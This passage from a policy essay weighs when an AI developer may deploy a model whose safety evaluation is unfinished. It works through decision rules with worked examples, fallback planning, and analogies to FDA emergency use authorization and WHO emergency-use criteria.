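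Releasing a model does not stop a rival from releasing one. *Fable 5 ban* reports that two of the open-weight releases were already under way when the government issued its order, so keeping Fable 5 on sale would not have prevented them. Predictions about rivals also need checking. In June, the Chinese security company 360 announced that it had a tool equal to Anthropic's Mythos, but an announcement is weak evidence of what a tool can do.

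Developers also do not always feel they have to match one another. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down. The pause shows that a leading company can stop some work while its main competitor continues, though one case does not prove that other companies will follow.

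The argument helps estimate marginal risk, especially when the rival's model is already public, as GLM-5.2 was when Hugging Face used it. It can justify a lower estimate of a release's harm, but not the claim that anyone needs the release.

### Keeping fallbacks ready

O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy advised developers to prepare for hosted models that turn out to be dangerous after release by agreeing on fallbacks in advance with users whose work is critical to safety. A developer could keep a model running for an approved list of these users while cutting off everyone else, or move these users to a previous model, ordinary software or human operators. They wanted terms of use or contracts to require such plans, and developers to contact these users first when a model goes down.

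They also noted that a contract guaranteeing a minimum uptime could lead a developer to rush a dangerous model back into service, so they recommended exceptions for emergencies. They warned that planning a fallback could be worse than limiting AI's role from the start, and gave the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as an example.

Adoption since then looks partial. Anthropic's automatic switch to Opus 4.8 applies one of these ideas, but only to blocked requests. The return of Mythos 5 to approved organisations resembled the approved list, but it came two weeks after the shutdown and on the government's terms. An American bill described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, which covers withdrawing a model but not necessarily what its users would do next. No major developer appears to have announced writing agreed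 fallbacks into its contracts with safety-critical customers, though some may do so privately. After the June order, Forrester was still advising customers to test fallback models before they needed them and to list every process that depended on a single model.

### The evidence to demand in writing

The person deciding on an exception should ask for a short, dated file containing:

- the harm expected without the new model, who would suffer it and by when;
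- the minimum performance that would prevent the harm, set before anyone compares the candidates;
- results for each candidate, and for the new model, on the same sample of real work;
- copies of requests for access or permission, with the replies;
- the time needed to start each fallback, and the time needed to finish the evaluation;
- any single event that could disable several fallbacks, including the reason the usual one failed;
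- the date on which each lost fallback disappeared, and who removed it.

Someone with no stake in the release should check the file, ideally by trying the most promising rejected fallback. Fazl Barez of Oxford made a similar point about GPT-6.1. He welcomed OpenAI's decision but said that such choices should not rest on a company's voluntary process alone. If there is no time for an outside check, the file should name the person who vouches for each entry. Any fallback marked "not tried" is still a possible alternative.

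## Decision rules for acting on incomplete evidence

Losing the last fallback strengthens the case for deploying an untested model. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers several rules for this situation, drawn from economics, statistics and medicine. They differ mainly in how much weight they give a disaster of unknown probability. A small worked example shows how much stronger the case becomes. Its figures are hypothetical, and it does not describe any developer's actual decision.

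Suppose an emergency will cause harm *L* = 100 if nobody acts. All harms are measured in the same unit, such as lives or millions of dollars. The new model would avert a share *m* = 0.9 of that harm, and the fallback would avert *f* = 0.8. The model has a serious defect with probability *p*, and the defect would cause further harm *H* = 1,000. The fallback has no such defect.

If the new model averted only 0.75 of the harm, the fallback would do more good at less risk, so nobody should choose the model, and no decision rule is needed to settle the matter. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports near-consensus on discarding any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. It adds that no single rule is best for choosing among the remaining options.

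### Expected value with and without a fallback

The expected-value rule multiplies each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best average. Switching from the fallback to the new model averts an extra (*m* − *f*)*L*, which is 10, and adds an expected harm of *pH*. The new model is the better choice when

(*m* − *f*)*L* > *pH*

With these figures, *p*, the probability that the model has the defect at all, must be below 1%. The rule of three bounds a different quantity, the failure rate per use.

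If the fallback fails, *f* = 0 and the alternative to the model is doing nothing. The model's advantage then rises from 10 to 90, and the limit on *p* rises to 9%.

Losing the fallback can justify accepting more risk, but it doesn't make the model any less dangerous. If *p* is 5%, deploying the model brings an expected harm of 50 whether or not the fallback works, while the gain is 10 if the fallback works and 90 if it doesn't. People who badly need the model may be tempted to underestimate *p*, so one precaution is to have someone estimate it before learning whether the fallback works.

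Losing the fallback also does little to justify deploying a model that could cause a much larger disaster. If *H* is 100,000, the limit without a fallback is only 0.09%, or about 1 in 1,100.

Doctors face a similar choice when they consider treating a patient who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the medical version. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it, a doctor with no further test available should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

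1 / (1 + benefit/harm)

Here the benefit is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much it harms a patient who does not. For the AI model, the benefit is 90, the amount a sound model averts. The harm is 910, because a defective model causes 1,000 but still averts 90. The formula gives 0.91, so the developer must be at least 91% sure that the model is sound, which is equivalent to the 9% limit on *p*.

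Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the harm. This mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault exists and a 20% chance that anyone triggers it, causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 10. A developer who uses the 20% chance to reduce *p* from 5% to 1%, and again to reduce *H* from 1,000 to 200, gets an expected harm of only 2.

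They also let patients give more weight to harm from treatment than to harm from the disease. A developer or government might likewise think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Giving *H* twice the weight would lower the limit from 9% to 4.5%.

### When to finish a test first

A developer can also run one more test before deciding. Suppose the fallback has gone and a test would catch a share *s* of defects without ever raising a false alarm. It takes *t* days, and each day costs *c* because the emergency continues. If the test finds a defect, the developer holds the model back, which avoids *H* but gives up the *mL* that the model would have averted. Compared with deploying at once, the wait is worthwhile when

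*ps*(*H* − *mL*) > *ct*

With *p* = 5%, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 5, the left side is 0.05 × 0.6 × 910, or 27.3. At 5 a day, the test is worth waiting for if it takes about five days or less.

Deploying at once is better than doing nothing here, with an expected gain of 90 − 50 = 40. But running a three-day test first raises the expected gain to 52.3, even after subtracting 15 for the delay. The fact that a model is better than nothing therefore doesn't by itself justify skipping a short test.

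Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for this kind of choice. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test in between. For the three-day test in the example, the developer should deploy at once if *p* is below about 2.7%, hold the model back without testing if *p* is above about 16.5%, and test first in between. At *p* = 12%, deploying immediately would be worse than doing nothing, but testing first and deploying only after a clean result would bring an expected gain of about 20.

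If the fallback were still working and *p* were 5%, the developer would keep the fallback whatever the same test found, because even a clean result would reduce the probability of a defect only to about 2.1%, above the 1% limit. The test would have to catch about 81% of defects to change the decision.

#### Choosing which test to run

Tests differ greatly in how much a clean result should reduce *p*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate the reduction with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a defect by how many times as likely the result is from a defective model as from an acceptable one. In one example, a benchmark of 520 prompts is used to distinguish a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. If the higher rate counts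 as the defect, a *p* of 5% falls only to about 3.9%.

Kaur also considers a red-team exercise that would draw out the harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such exercise finds nothing, *p* falls from 5% to about 0.6%, enough to justify deployment even with the fallback working. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a real red team performs this well. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer with only a few days should choose the test that best separates safe models from dangerous ones, even if it uses far fewer prompts. Under pressure, developers are likely to choose a less discriminating test with more prompts.

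### Rules that need no probability

Often nobody can give a defensible figure for *p*. Two older rules do without one and look only at what would happen in each case. Without a fallback, the total harm in the example is:

| | The model is sound | The model is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | 1,010 |
| Do not deploy | 100 | 100 |

Under the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst loss is 1,010 from deploying and 100 from not deploying, so a decision-maker following the rule would not deploy the model, even if the chance of a defect were one in a billion.

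Maximin can favour deploying a model, although people often think of it as the cautious rule, because it selects the option whose worst outcome is least harmful. If the emergency would cause harm of 2,000 without the model, and total harm would be only 1,200 even with a defective model, maximin favours deployment.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, thought Wald's rule too pessimistic and proposed minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result possible in the same circumstances. Deploying a defective model causes a regret of 910, because the developer could have held it back. Holding back a sound model causes a regret of 90. Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again to hold the model back.

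*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, although the two rules agree only in special cases. They give different answers here if the emergency would cause harm of 700. Failing to deploy a sound model would then cause a regret of 630, compared with 370 for deploying a defective one, so minimax regret favours deployment. Maximin is still against deployment, because the worst total harm is 1,070 with the model and 700 without it.

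Minimax regret seems more reasonable than maximin for an emergency, because it counts the harm from doing nothing in every case, including the likely one where the model is sound. But neither rule uses the developer's evidence about *p*, even when that evidence is good.

### Deploying to a share of users

Minimax regret gives a different answer if the developer can deploy the model to only some users. Suppose it serves a share *d* of them, and both the benefit and the harm scale with that share. If the model is sound, the regret is 90(1 − *d*), because the remaining users go without it. If the model is defective, the regret is 910*d*. A larger share reduces the first figure and increases the second, so the maximum regret is smallest where they are equal:

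90(1 − *d*) = 910*d*

The solution is a 9% rollout (*d* = 0.09), with a maximum regret of about 82. If the fallback still works, the same method gives a 1% rollout.

The 9% rollout and the 9% limit on *p* both equal *mL*/*H*, but they mean different things. Under the expected-value rule, every user would get the model if *p* were 5%, and none would if it were 10%. Under minimax regret, 9% of users would get it in either case.

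The small rollout reduces the maximum regret only from 90 to 82, and if *p* is really 5%, it lowers the expected gain from 40 to 3.6. Its main advantage is that the developer can learn from real use and adjust the share.

Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, made this argument about medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) either approves a new drug or rejects it, so almost no patients receive it before the decision and any number may receive it afterwards. Manski proposed letting use grow as evidence accumulates. The share of patients who get the new drug would be

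(best case − current treatment) / (best case − worst case)

In one of Manski's invented examples, patients with a deadly disease live an average of 3.5 of the next five years on the current treatment. Nothing is known about the new drug, so its average could be anywhere from zero to five years. The formula gives the drug to 1.5/5, or 30%, of patients. Each year's data on deaths narrow the range, and the share of new patients given the drug changes to 28%, 35%, 50%, 98% and finally 100%.

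Similarly, in the AI example, if early use showed that a defect could cause harm of at most 500, the rollout would double to 18%.

Manski suggested that the FDA grant limited-term sales licences. A company could sell up to a fixed quantity of a drug for a fixed period while longer trials continued, and the FDA would revise the limit as results came in. A developer that hosts its model could similarly set a temporary cap on users or requests.

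One objection is that a partial rollout treats people with the same need differently. Manski replies that random selection gives everyone the same chance of being selected, and that societies already accept this in clinical trials and draft lotteries. The objection is stronger in an emergency, because a 9% rollout leaves 91% of people without help. A developer could choose the people in greatest need instead of drawing lots, but it would then learn less about how the model works for everyone else.

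The calculation also depends on harm growing in proportion to the rollout, which it would not if one user or one leaked copy could cause all the harm.

### The value of waiting when deployment is irreversible

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Economists have studied irreversible choices like this since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry published on the same problem. In the standard example, a landowner can clear a forest now or leave it standing. Clearing it ends the choice, while leaving it lets the owner decide later, knowing more about what the forest is worth. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value" or "quasi-option value."

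Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows how to calculate option value. It is the expected value when the owner can learn the facts before choosing, minus the expected value of the better choice made on averages alone. It is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn.

In the AI example with *p* = 5% and no fallback, deploying is the best choice on average, with an expected gain of 40. If the developer could learn for certain whether the model was defective, it would deploy only sound models and gain 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. The option value is the difference, 45.5. For a test that catches 60% of defects, the option value is 27.3. This is the same figure as in the calculation of whether to test first, so a developer that has already counted the value of a test should not add option value as a further reason to wait.

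#### How much reversibility matters

A developer that can withdraw its model has less reason to delay deployment for a test. Suppose it hosts the model and would notice a defect early enough to switch the model off after a tenth of the harm and a tenth of the benefit had occurred. The net damage from a defective model would fall from 910 to 91, and the 60% test would be worth a delay of about half a day instead of more than five days. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the same unfinished evaluation could justify deploying a hosted model immediately but not publishing its weights.

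Waiting is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing when the ignorance cannot be resolved. A developer that has stopped its evaluation and moved the testers to other work therefore gains little by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, adds that a series of decisions contains a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limit on possible losses and a meaningful choice still to make.

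The source of the information also matters. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. This is true of laboratory tests, but some faults in AI models appear only in use. Early versions of Mythos Preview, for example, caused incidents that Anthropic's audits had not predicted. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI works in its own organisation. A pilot costs something but provides that knowledge before the company commits.

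In economic models of technology adoption, the best pace also depends on how people learn. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises two such models. In one, society learns about a technology's risks over time, and gradual adoption is best. In the other, people learn by adopting the technology, which generally favours moving faster. The case for deploying before an evaluation is finished therefore depends partly on whether supervised use is more likely than the missing tests to reveal the defect that matters.

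Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where money spent on controls may be unrecoverable, but warming that occurs during a delay may also be irreversible. In an emergency, people may die while the developer waits, and the cost per day, *c*, has to include those deaths.

There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A developer may likewise learn more by improving its estimates of *L* and *H* than by refining its calculation of the value of waiting.

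### When both choices could be catastrophic

The precautionary principle is the rule people most often invoke against deploying an untested technology. In its usual form, the principle is that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protecting people from serious or irreversible harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues for an international duty to regulate AI, describes how the principle spread from environmental protection to public health and dangerous technologies. It also discusses whether the principle requires regulation or only justifies it, and how much costs and benefits should count.

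The principle is sensible for an ordinary release, because waiting does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which applies the principle to AI welfare, stresses that it requires only measures with relatively small downsides. In an emergency with no fallback, holding the model back no longer meets that condition.

Suppose a fast-spreading epidemic would cause harm of 100,000, and a defect in the only model that could help contain it would also cause 100,000. The principle says to act against the epidemic without waiting for certainty, which means using the model. It also says to guard against the defect without waiting for certainty, which means not using it. The principle gives no answer unless someone adds a way to compare the two dangers. The other rules do give answers, though not the same ones:

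| Rule | Original example, no fallback | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Deploy if *p* is below 9% | Deploy if *p* is below 90% |
| Maximin | Do not deploy | Do not deploy |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | Do not deploy | Deploy |
| Minimax regret, partial rollout | Deploy to 9% of users | Deploy to 90% of users |

Maximin narrowly rules out using the model in the epidemic. The worst total is 110,000 with the model, because it still leaves a tenth of the epidemic's harm, and 100,000 without it. Someone who thought a defect very unlikely would find it hard to defend letting the epidemic run its course on that basis.

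*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* observes that the precautionary principle applies only when a danger is likely enough to take seriously, so it cannot guide people who don't know whether the danger is that likely. This is common after an unfinished evaluation, since the missing tests are often the ones that would have settled the question.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, offer a way to handle dangers that are hard to classify as possible or impossible. They give each possibility a number from 0 to 1, called its degree of membership, to show how seriously to take it. These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to one. If a sound model gets a weight of 1 and a defective one 0.2 in the original example, the regret of 910 counts as 182, and the best rollout under minimax regret rises from 9% to about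 33%.

The paper also allows for an unforeseen possibility, provided the decision-maker can set limits on how good or bad it might be. It uses the precautionary principle as an example. Setting such limits would make the principle more usable, because its supporters would have to say how bad a surprise could be. But someone still has to choose the weights and limits, and the paper leaves open whether decision-makers would find the method helpful.

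### Working with guesses

In all these calculations, *p* and *H* are guesses, so any single answer is an opinion made to look exact. The usual response is to try many values and see whether the decision changes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models economists use to study climate policy, calls this the most common method when nobody can assign probabilities.

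The table gives the highest acceptable *p* under the expected-value rule:

| Harm from a defect (*H*) | Fallback working | No fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.09% |

Suppose a developer's advisers estimate that *p* is between 2% and 5% and *H* is between 1,000 and 10,000. If the fallback still works, the developer should keep using it for any values in these ranges. If the fallback no longer works, the developer should deploy if *H* is below about 1,800 and should not deploy if *H* is above about 4,500, for any *p* in the range. Between those two values of *H*, the decision also depends on *p*. The advisers should therefore start by asking how much damage the defect could do and whether limits on use would reduce it.

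The benefit of an untested model is also a guess. If the new model averts 85% of the harm instead of 90%, its advantage over the fallback falls from 10 to 5, and the limit on *p* halves from 1% to 0.5%. Without a fallback, the same error lowers the limit only from 9% to 8.5%. A developer replacing a working fallback therefore needs much better evidence of the model's performance than one without a fallback.

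#### Limits on what the missing tests could show

A developer can replace some of the guesswork about missing tests with bounds, using a method that Dominitz and Manski describe for surveys in which some people do not reply. The developer first calculates bounds without assuming anything about the missing results, then adds assumptions one at a time.

Suppose a developer finished 80% of its planned tests and the model failed 2% of them. The failure rate across all planned tests would be between 1.6%, if the model passed every missing test, and 21.6%, if it failed them all. A developer that reports 2% as the overall rate is assuming that the missing tests resemble the finished ones, which is hard to believe if it dropped the slow expert work and kept the automated benchmarks. It could make the weaker assumption that the model would fail the missing tests at most five times as often as the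 finished ones, which gives an upper limit of 3.6%.

These figures measure test failures rather than serious defects, so they do not give *p* directly. They do show how much of a reassuring result comes from the tests and how much from an assumption. Dominitz and Manski state as a law that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

Ranges can also mislead if people choose them to get the answer they want, so the developer should fix them before calculating the result. The range for *p* should extend further above the best estimate than below it, because unfinished testing usually makes a model look safer than it is.

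Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, recommend that whoever makes such a decision also write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. They worry that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a convincing safety argument that nobody involved really understands. They tried the method on two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tested whether it distinguishes decision-makers who understand the argument from those who do not. Even so, a written note that *p* came from one engineer's estimate, or that nobody could explain the figure for *H*, would help a reviewer decide what to check first.

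## How emergency authorization works in medicine

Medical regulators also have to act on incomplete evidence, and the United States has a written procedure for it. During a declared emergency, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which permits the use of an unapproved drug, vaccine, test or other device, or a new use of an approved one. Congress created the procedure in 2003 for military emergencies and extended it to domestic and public health emergencies in 2004. The evidence on how EUAs work comes from medicine, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy.

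### From the declaration to the decision

Before an EUA can be issued, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must declare that circumstances justify emergency authorizations. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* lists four possible grounds: a domestic emergency, a military emergency, a public health emergency, or a "material threat" to national security or to the health of Americans abroad. Apart from one military ground added in 2017, the danger must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, so a cyberattack on civilians would not qualify.

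The Secretary can act before any harm occurs, because a "significant potential" for an emergency is enough. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page records an August 2025 finding of this kind about New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living flesh. For COVID-19, the Secretary made the finding on 4 February 2020 and issued the declaration covering drugs and vaccines on 27 March.

A company or government agency then sends the FDA a request. According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), still the agency's general guidance, the request should describe the product, the need for it, any approved alternatives, and all the evidence on safety and effectiveness. The applicant should also list the gaps in its data and send the records of every patient who died during the clinical studies. If the agency has already reviewed the data,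 it can decide within hours or days. In a sudden emergency it will consider an incomplete request, but it warns that missing data may lead to delay or refusal.

The FDA can authorize the product only if it concludes that:

- the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition;
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the available scientific evidence, that the product may be effective;
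- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

The product has to meet all four criteria, so the lack of an alternative cannot make up for weak evidence of benefit.

The FDA treats an approved alternative as unavailable if there is not enough of it to meet the whole need, and as inadequate if, for example, some patients are allergic to it or cannot swallow the tablet. An approved drug can therefore be adequate for most patients but not for all. Similarly, if an older AI model serves most customers well enough, the case for deploying a new one before its safety evaluation is finished applies only to the remaining customers.

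#### Conditions and endings

Emergency use does not legally count as a clinical trial, so the usual rules on informed consent do not apply. The FDA must instead make sure, as far as the emergency allows, that patients know the product has only emergency authorization, what its benefits and risks are, how much about them is unknown, and that they may refuse it. Doctors get similar information, usually on a fact sheet of a few pages. For an unapproved product, the FDA must also set conditions for reporting harmful effects and for its own access to the manufacturer's records. It can also limit who distributes the product, who administers it and which patients receive it.

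An EUA has no fixed expiry date. Before 2013, a declaration lapsed after one year unless the Secretary renewed it. Congress replaced that limit with a weaker one. If an authorization lasts more than a year, the government must explain to the applicant in writing what stands in the way of full approval and what each side should do about it, but the exception stays in force until someone acts to end it.

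An EUA ends when the Secretary terminates the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorization. The FDA must review each authorization periodically and can revise or revoke it if the emergency has passed, the product no longer meets the criteria, or public safety requires it. Grounds include harmful effects, a bad factory inspection, and new evidence that the product does not work. Patients already taking an unapproved product may continue after the authorization ends if their doctor finds it necessary. The FDA must publish every authorization and revocation with its reasons, which lets outsiders check the decision even though the statute leaves it to the agency's discretion.

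### "May be effective" and the ordinary standard

For ordinary approval, a drug company needs "substantial evidence" that its product works, which normally means well-controlled clinical trials. The standard for an emergency use authorization (EUA) is lower (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021; Food and Drug Law Institute, *FDA Emergency Use Authorization*, 2021). For an EUA, the FDA can rely on animal studies, laboratory results, foreign trials and reports from individual patients. For some diagnostic tests, it may accept laboratory data alone.

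In an emergency, the FDA weighs a product's risks against its benefits rather than applying a separate, lower safety standard. A riskier product therefore needs a larger likely benefit, as under the expected-value rule, but the FDA uses no fixed numbers. It counts "potential" risks even if no patient has yet suffered them, but it also counts potential benefits, which an optimistic applicant could exploit.

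The FDA expects stronger evidence when it authorizes a product before an emergency than during one. It has said that, except in the most catastrophic scenarios, only fairly mature products are likely to qualify, those with demonstrated safety data and advanced tests of effectiveness. An AI developer preparing for a possible emergency would likewise have little excuse for leaving its tests unfinished.

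### The minimum for COVID-19 vaccines

The "may be effective" standard would have allowed the FDA to accept quite thin evidence for a COVID-19 vaccine. But the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) called for clear and compelling results from at least one well-designed Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing. The main reason was that millions of healthy people might receive the vaccine, and they should not take some risks that a dying patient may reasonably accept.

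The emergency guidance compares with ordinary practice as follows:

| | Emergency authorization | Ordinary licence |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in COVID-19 cases compared with placebo | At least 50%, with the lower confidence limit above 30% | The same |
| Number of people in the safety data | Well over 3,000 vaccine recipients, followed for at least one month after the full course | Typically at least 3,000 |
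| Length of follow-up | A median of at least two months after the full course | Generally at least six months for safety |

The FDA saved time mainly by accepting a shorter follow-up than for a full licence, and it kept the same efficacy target. It also wanted enough severe cases to check that vaccination did not make the disease worse, and suggested that five in the placebo group would generally suffice.

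Krause and Gruber (2020), two officials from the agency's vaccine office, explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They wrote that harmful effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and assess them. Early antibody responses peak within about four weeks, so a second month could also show whether protection was fading quickly. They conceded that new vaccine technologies might justify a longer wait, and noted that draft World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines asked for three months of efficacy data.

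The minimum left much unknown. With a median follow-up of two months, up to half the recipients could have been followed for less time. If none of 3,000 recipients has a particular reaction, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its rate at about 0.1%, which could still mean 100,000 cases among 100 million people. The FDA therefore asked for active safety monitoring of people vaccinated under the EUA. It also expected companies to continue their placebo-controlled trials for as long as feasible and to apply for a full licence as soon as possible.

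Public trust was another reason for the minimum. When the FDA (2020) announced the guidance, Peter Marks, who led its vaccine centre, said clarity was "critical to building public confidence". The agency was under political pressure, and RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes reports that the White House had blocked stricter guidance. The FDA disclosed some of its advice in briefing papers for an advisory committee, then issued the guidance hours later. The guidance was not legally binding, but once it was public, anyone could see if the agency authorized a vaccine on less evidence than it recommended.

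#### A planned early look

The FDA expected that a company might apply based on an interim analysis, an early look at the results of a trial that is still running. The company sets the criteria for success in advance and gives the FDA its analysis plan, so it cannot stop when the results happen to look good and call that a success.

An AI evaluation that is cut short usually lacks this protection, because the testers stop when the emergency arrives, with whatever results they have. A developer could get closer to the medical model by deciding at the start which results would justify emergency use and by running the most informative tests early.

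### The WHO's criteria

The WHO's approach began with Ebola. By August 2014, researchers had several possible treatments that worked in animals, but none had completed clinical testing. *The 2014 Ebola outbreak* (Krech and Kieny, 2014) describes how a WHO panel concluded that doctors could ethically offer unproven treatments under certain conditions, including informed consent, transparency and community involvement. The panel also concluded that anyone who used such a treatment had a moral obligation to collect and share the data.

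The WHO later named this "monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions". It wanted to avoid the older term "compassionate use", which has no agreed definition and which, in some countries, does not require doctors to monitor safety or contribute evidence. The conditions before the latest update, listed in *Ethical Dimensions of Public Health Actions and Policies*, already allowed emergency use only if trials could not start immediately and both a research ethics committee and the national health authorities approved. *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* counts only two emergency use protocols among the 24 new ones that the WHO ethics committee reviewed in its Ebola work between August 2014 and April 2016.

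The update came after doctors had widely used unproven COVID-19 treatments outside trials. In the WHO's revised framework, Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials*, set out twelve criteria in four groups:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Justification | A public health emergency; no satisfactory proven treatment; no possibility of starting research immediately; scientific support and a favourable balance of risk and benefit; effective use of resources |
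| Oversight | Approval by an authority and an ethics committee; minimal risk; a plan for moving patients to research or regular care; fair access to scarce treatments |
| Consent | Individual informed consent; community engagement |
| Evidence | Monitoring, collecting and sharing data |

Laboratory or animal studies can be enough evidence, but a qualified scientific committee has to judge them, and its assessment should be public. The framework prohibits treatments known to be harmful, such as drinking chlorine dioxide, an industrial bleach, for COVID-19. It does not cover mass vaccination with new vaccines, for which the working group wanted separate guidance.

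The 2022 update also changed the ethical argument. Earlier versions relied on patients' freedom to choose and doctors' duty to help them. Mastroleo and colleagues considered this incomplete because one patient's choice can affect many others. Widespread use of an unproven drug can make it harder to recruit for the trials that would show whether it works and leave patients with other diseases short of medicine. For example, the WHO did not recommend the tuberculosis vaccine BCG against COVID-19, partly because newborns might have gone without it.

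The WHO also warns against using an emergency as a pretext for avoiding feasible trials. This rule would be demanding for AI developers because they can usually keep testing a model while customers use it, whereas doctors in an overwhelmed hospital may be unable to run a trial. A developer that stopped testing altogether would need a reason other than its customers' emergency.

### Expanded access for single patients

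Under FDA rules on expanded access, a doctor can request an experimental drug for a single patient without an EUA if the disease is serious or immediately life-threatening and no comparable or satisfactory treatment exists. The doctor must judge that the drug probably poses no greater risk than the disease. The FDA must find that the possible benefit justifies the risk, that the patient cannot get the drug through a trial, and that this use will not interfere with research needed for approval. The manufacturer must agree to supply the drug, and the patient must normally give informed consent. In an emergency, the FDA can approve the request by telephone and receive the paperwork later.

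In *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*, Singh (2015) argued that American mechanisms for such access could guide other countries facing outbreaks. Singh supported access when people face death or irreversible decline and have no effective alternative, but wanted robust monitoring to inform later development and licensing.

The FDA suggests that expanded access or a trial may be more suitable than an emergency use authorization (EUA) for a product with little or no evidence on its safety or effectiveness. The less is known about a product, the fewer people should receive it and the more closely they should be monitored. Hugging Face's narrow use of GLM-5.2 was closer to expanded access than to an EUA. A developer that has finished few safety tests could more easily justify a similarly narrow use than a release to all its customers.

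### How well the procedure fits an AI model

Most steps in the medical procedure have a possible equivalent for AI:

| Medical step | Possible AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Someone other than the developer confirms the emergency | The developer may be the first to claim one |
| Request | A file of finished tests, missing tests and known faults | Developers plan different tests |
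| Serious condition | A named harm and the date by which it will occur | Commercial losses can look like emergencies |
| May be effective | Results on a sample of the real work | Many safety tests do not measure usefulness |
| Benefits outweigh risks | A comparison like the worked example with *L*, *p* and *H* | The benefits and harms may have no common unit |
| No alternative | The no-alternative test | New models and access programmes appear quickly |
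| Fact sheet | A short notice of risks and missing tests | The people at risk may never see it |
| Reports of harmful effects | Logs and incident reports | The developer gets no logs from models on other people's machines |
| Revocation | Switching off a hosted model | The developer cannot recall published weights |

The EUA also separates roles. The Secretary declares the emergency, the applicant supplies the evidence, and the FDA decides. A developer acting alone would fill all three roles itself and have a financial stake in the decision, so it would lose much of the protection even if it copied the rest of the medical procedure.

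#### Consent and harm to third parties

A patient can read a fact sheet and refuse the drug, but the person who accepts the risk of an AI model may not be the one who bears it. A hospital's managers might agree to use an untested model whose mistakes would harm patients. If criminals misuse the model, their victims have no choice. A notice listing the missing tests would help customers decide whether to use the model, but it could not replace the consent of others at risk.

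Comparing benefits and risks is also harder when outsiders can be harmed. Under an EUA, the people who may benefit from a drug are mostly the people who may suffer its side effects. An AI model, by contrast, could help one company while giving an attacker the means to harm thousands of strangers. The WHO's concern for third parties is therefore a better starting point for AI than the EUA's narrower comparison, although the WHO was considering shortages and disrupted research, not deliberate misuse.

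#### Copies and updates

The FDA can limit who distributes a product, and when an emergency declaration ends, it must allow time for the return or disposal of unapproved stock. Similar controls could work for a hosted model, but published weights cannot be recalled, so an emergency exception for them would in practice be permanent.

A developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas nobody can take back a vaccine dose after the injection. It is also easier to keep testing a model after release than a vaccine. The FDA worried that volunteers would leave vaccine trials once they could get the vaccine elsewhere, but most tests of a model run on a copy, so customers' use doesn't disrupt them.

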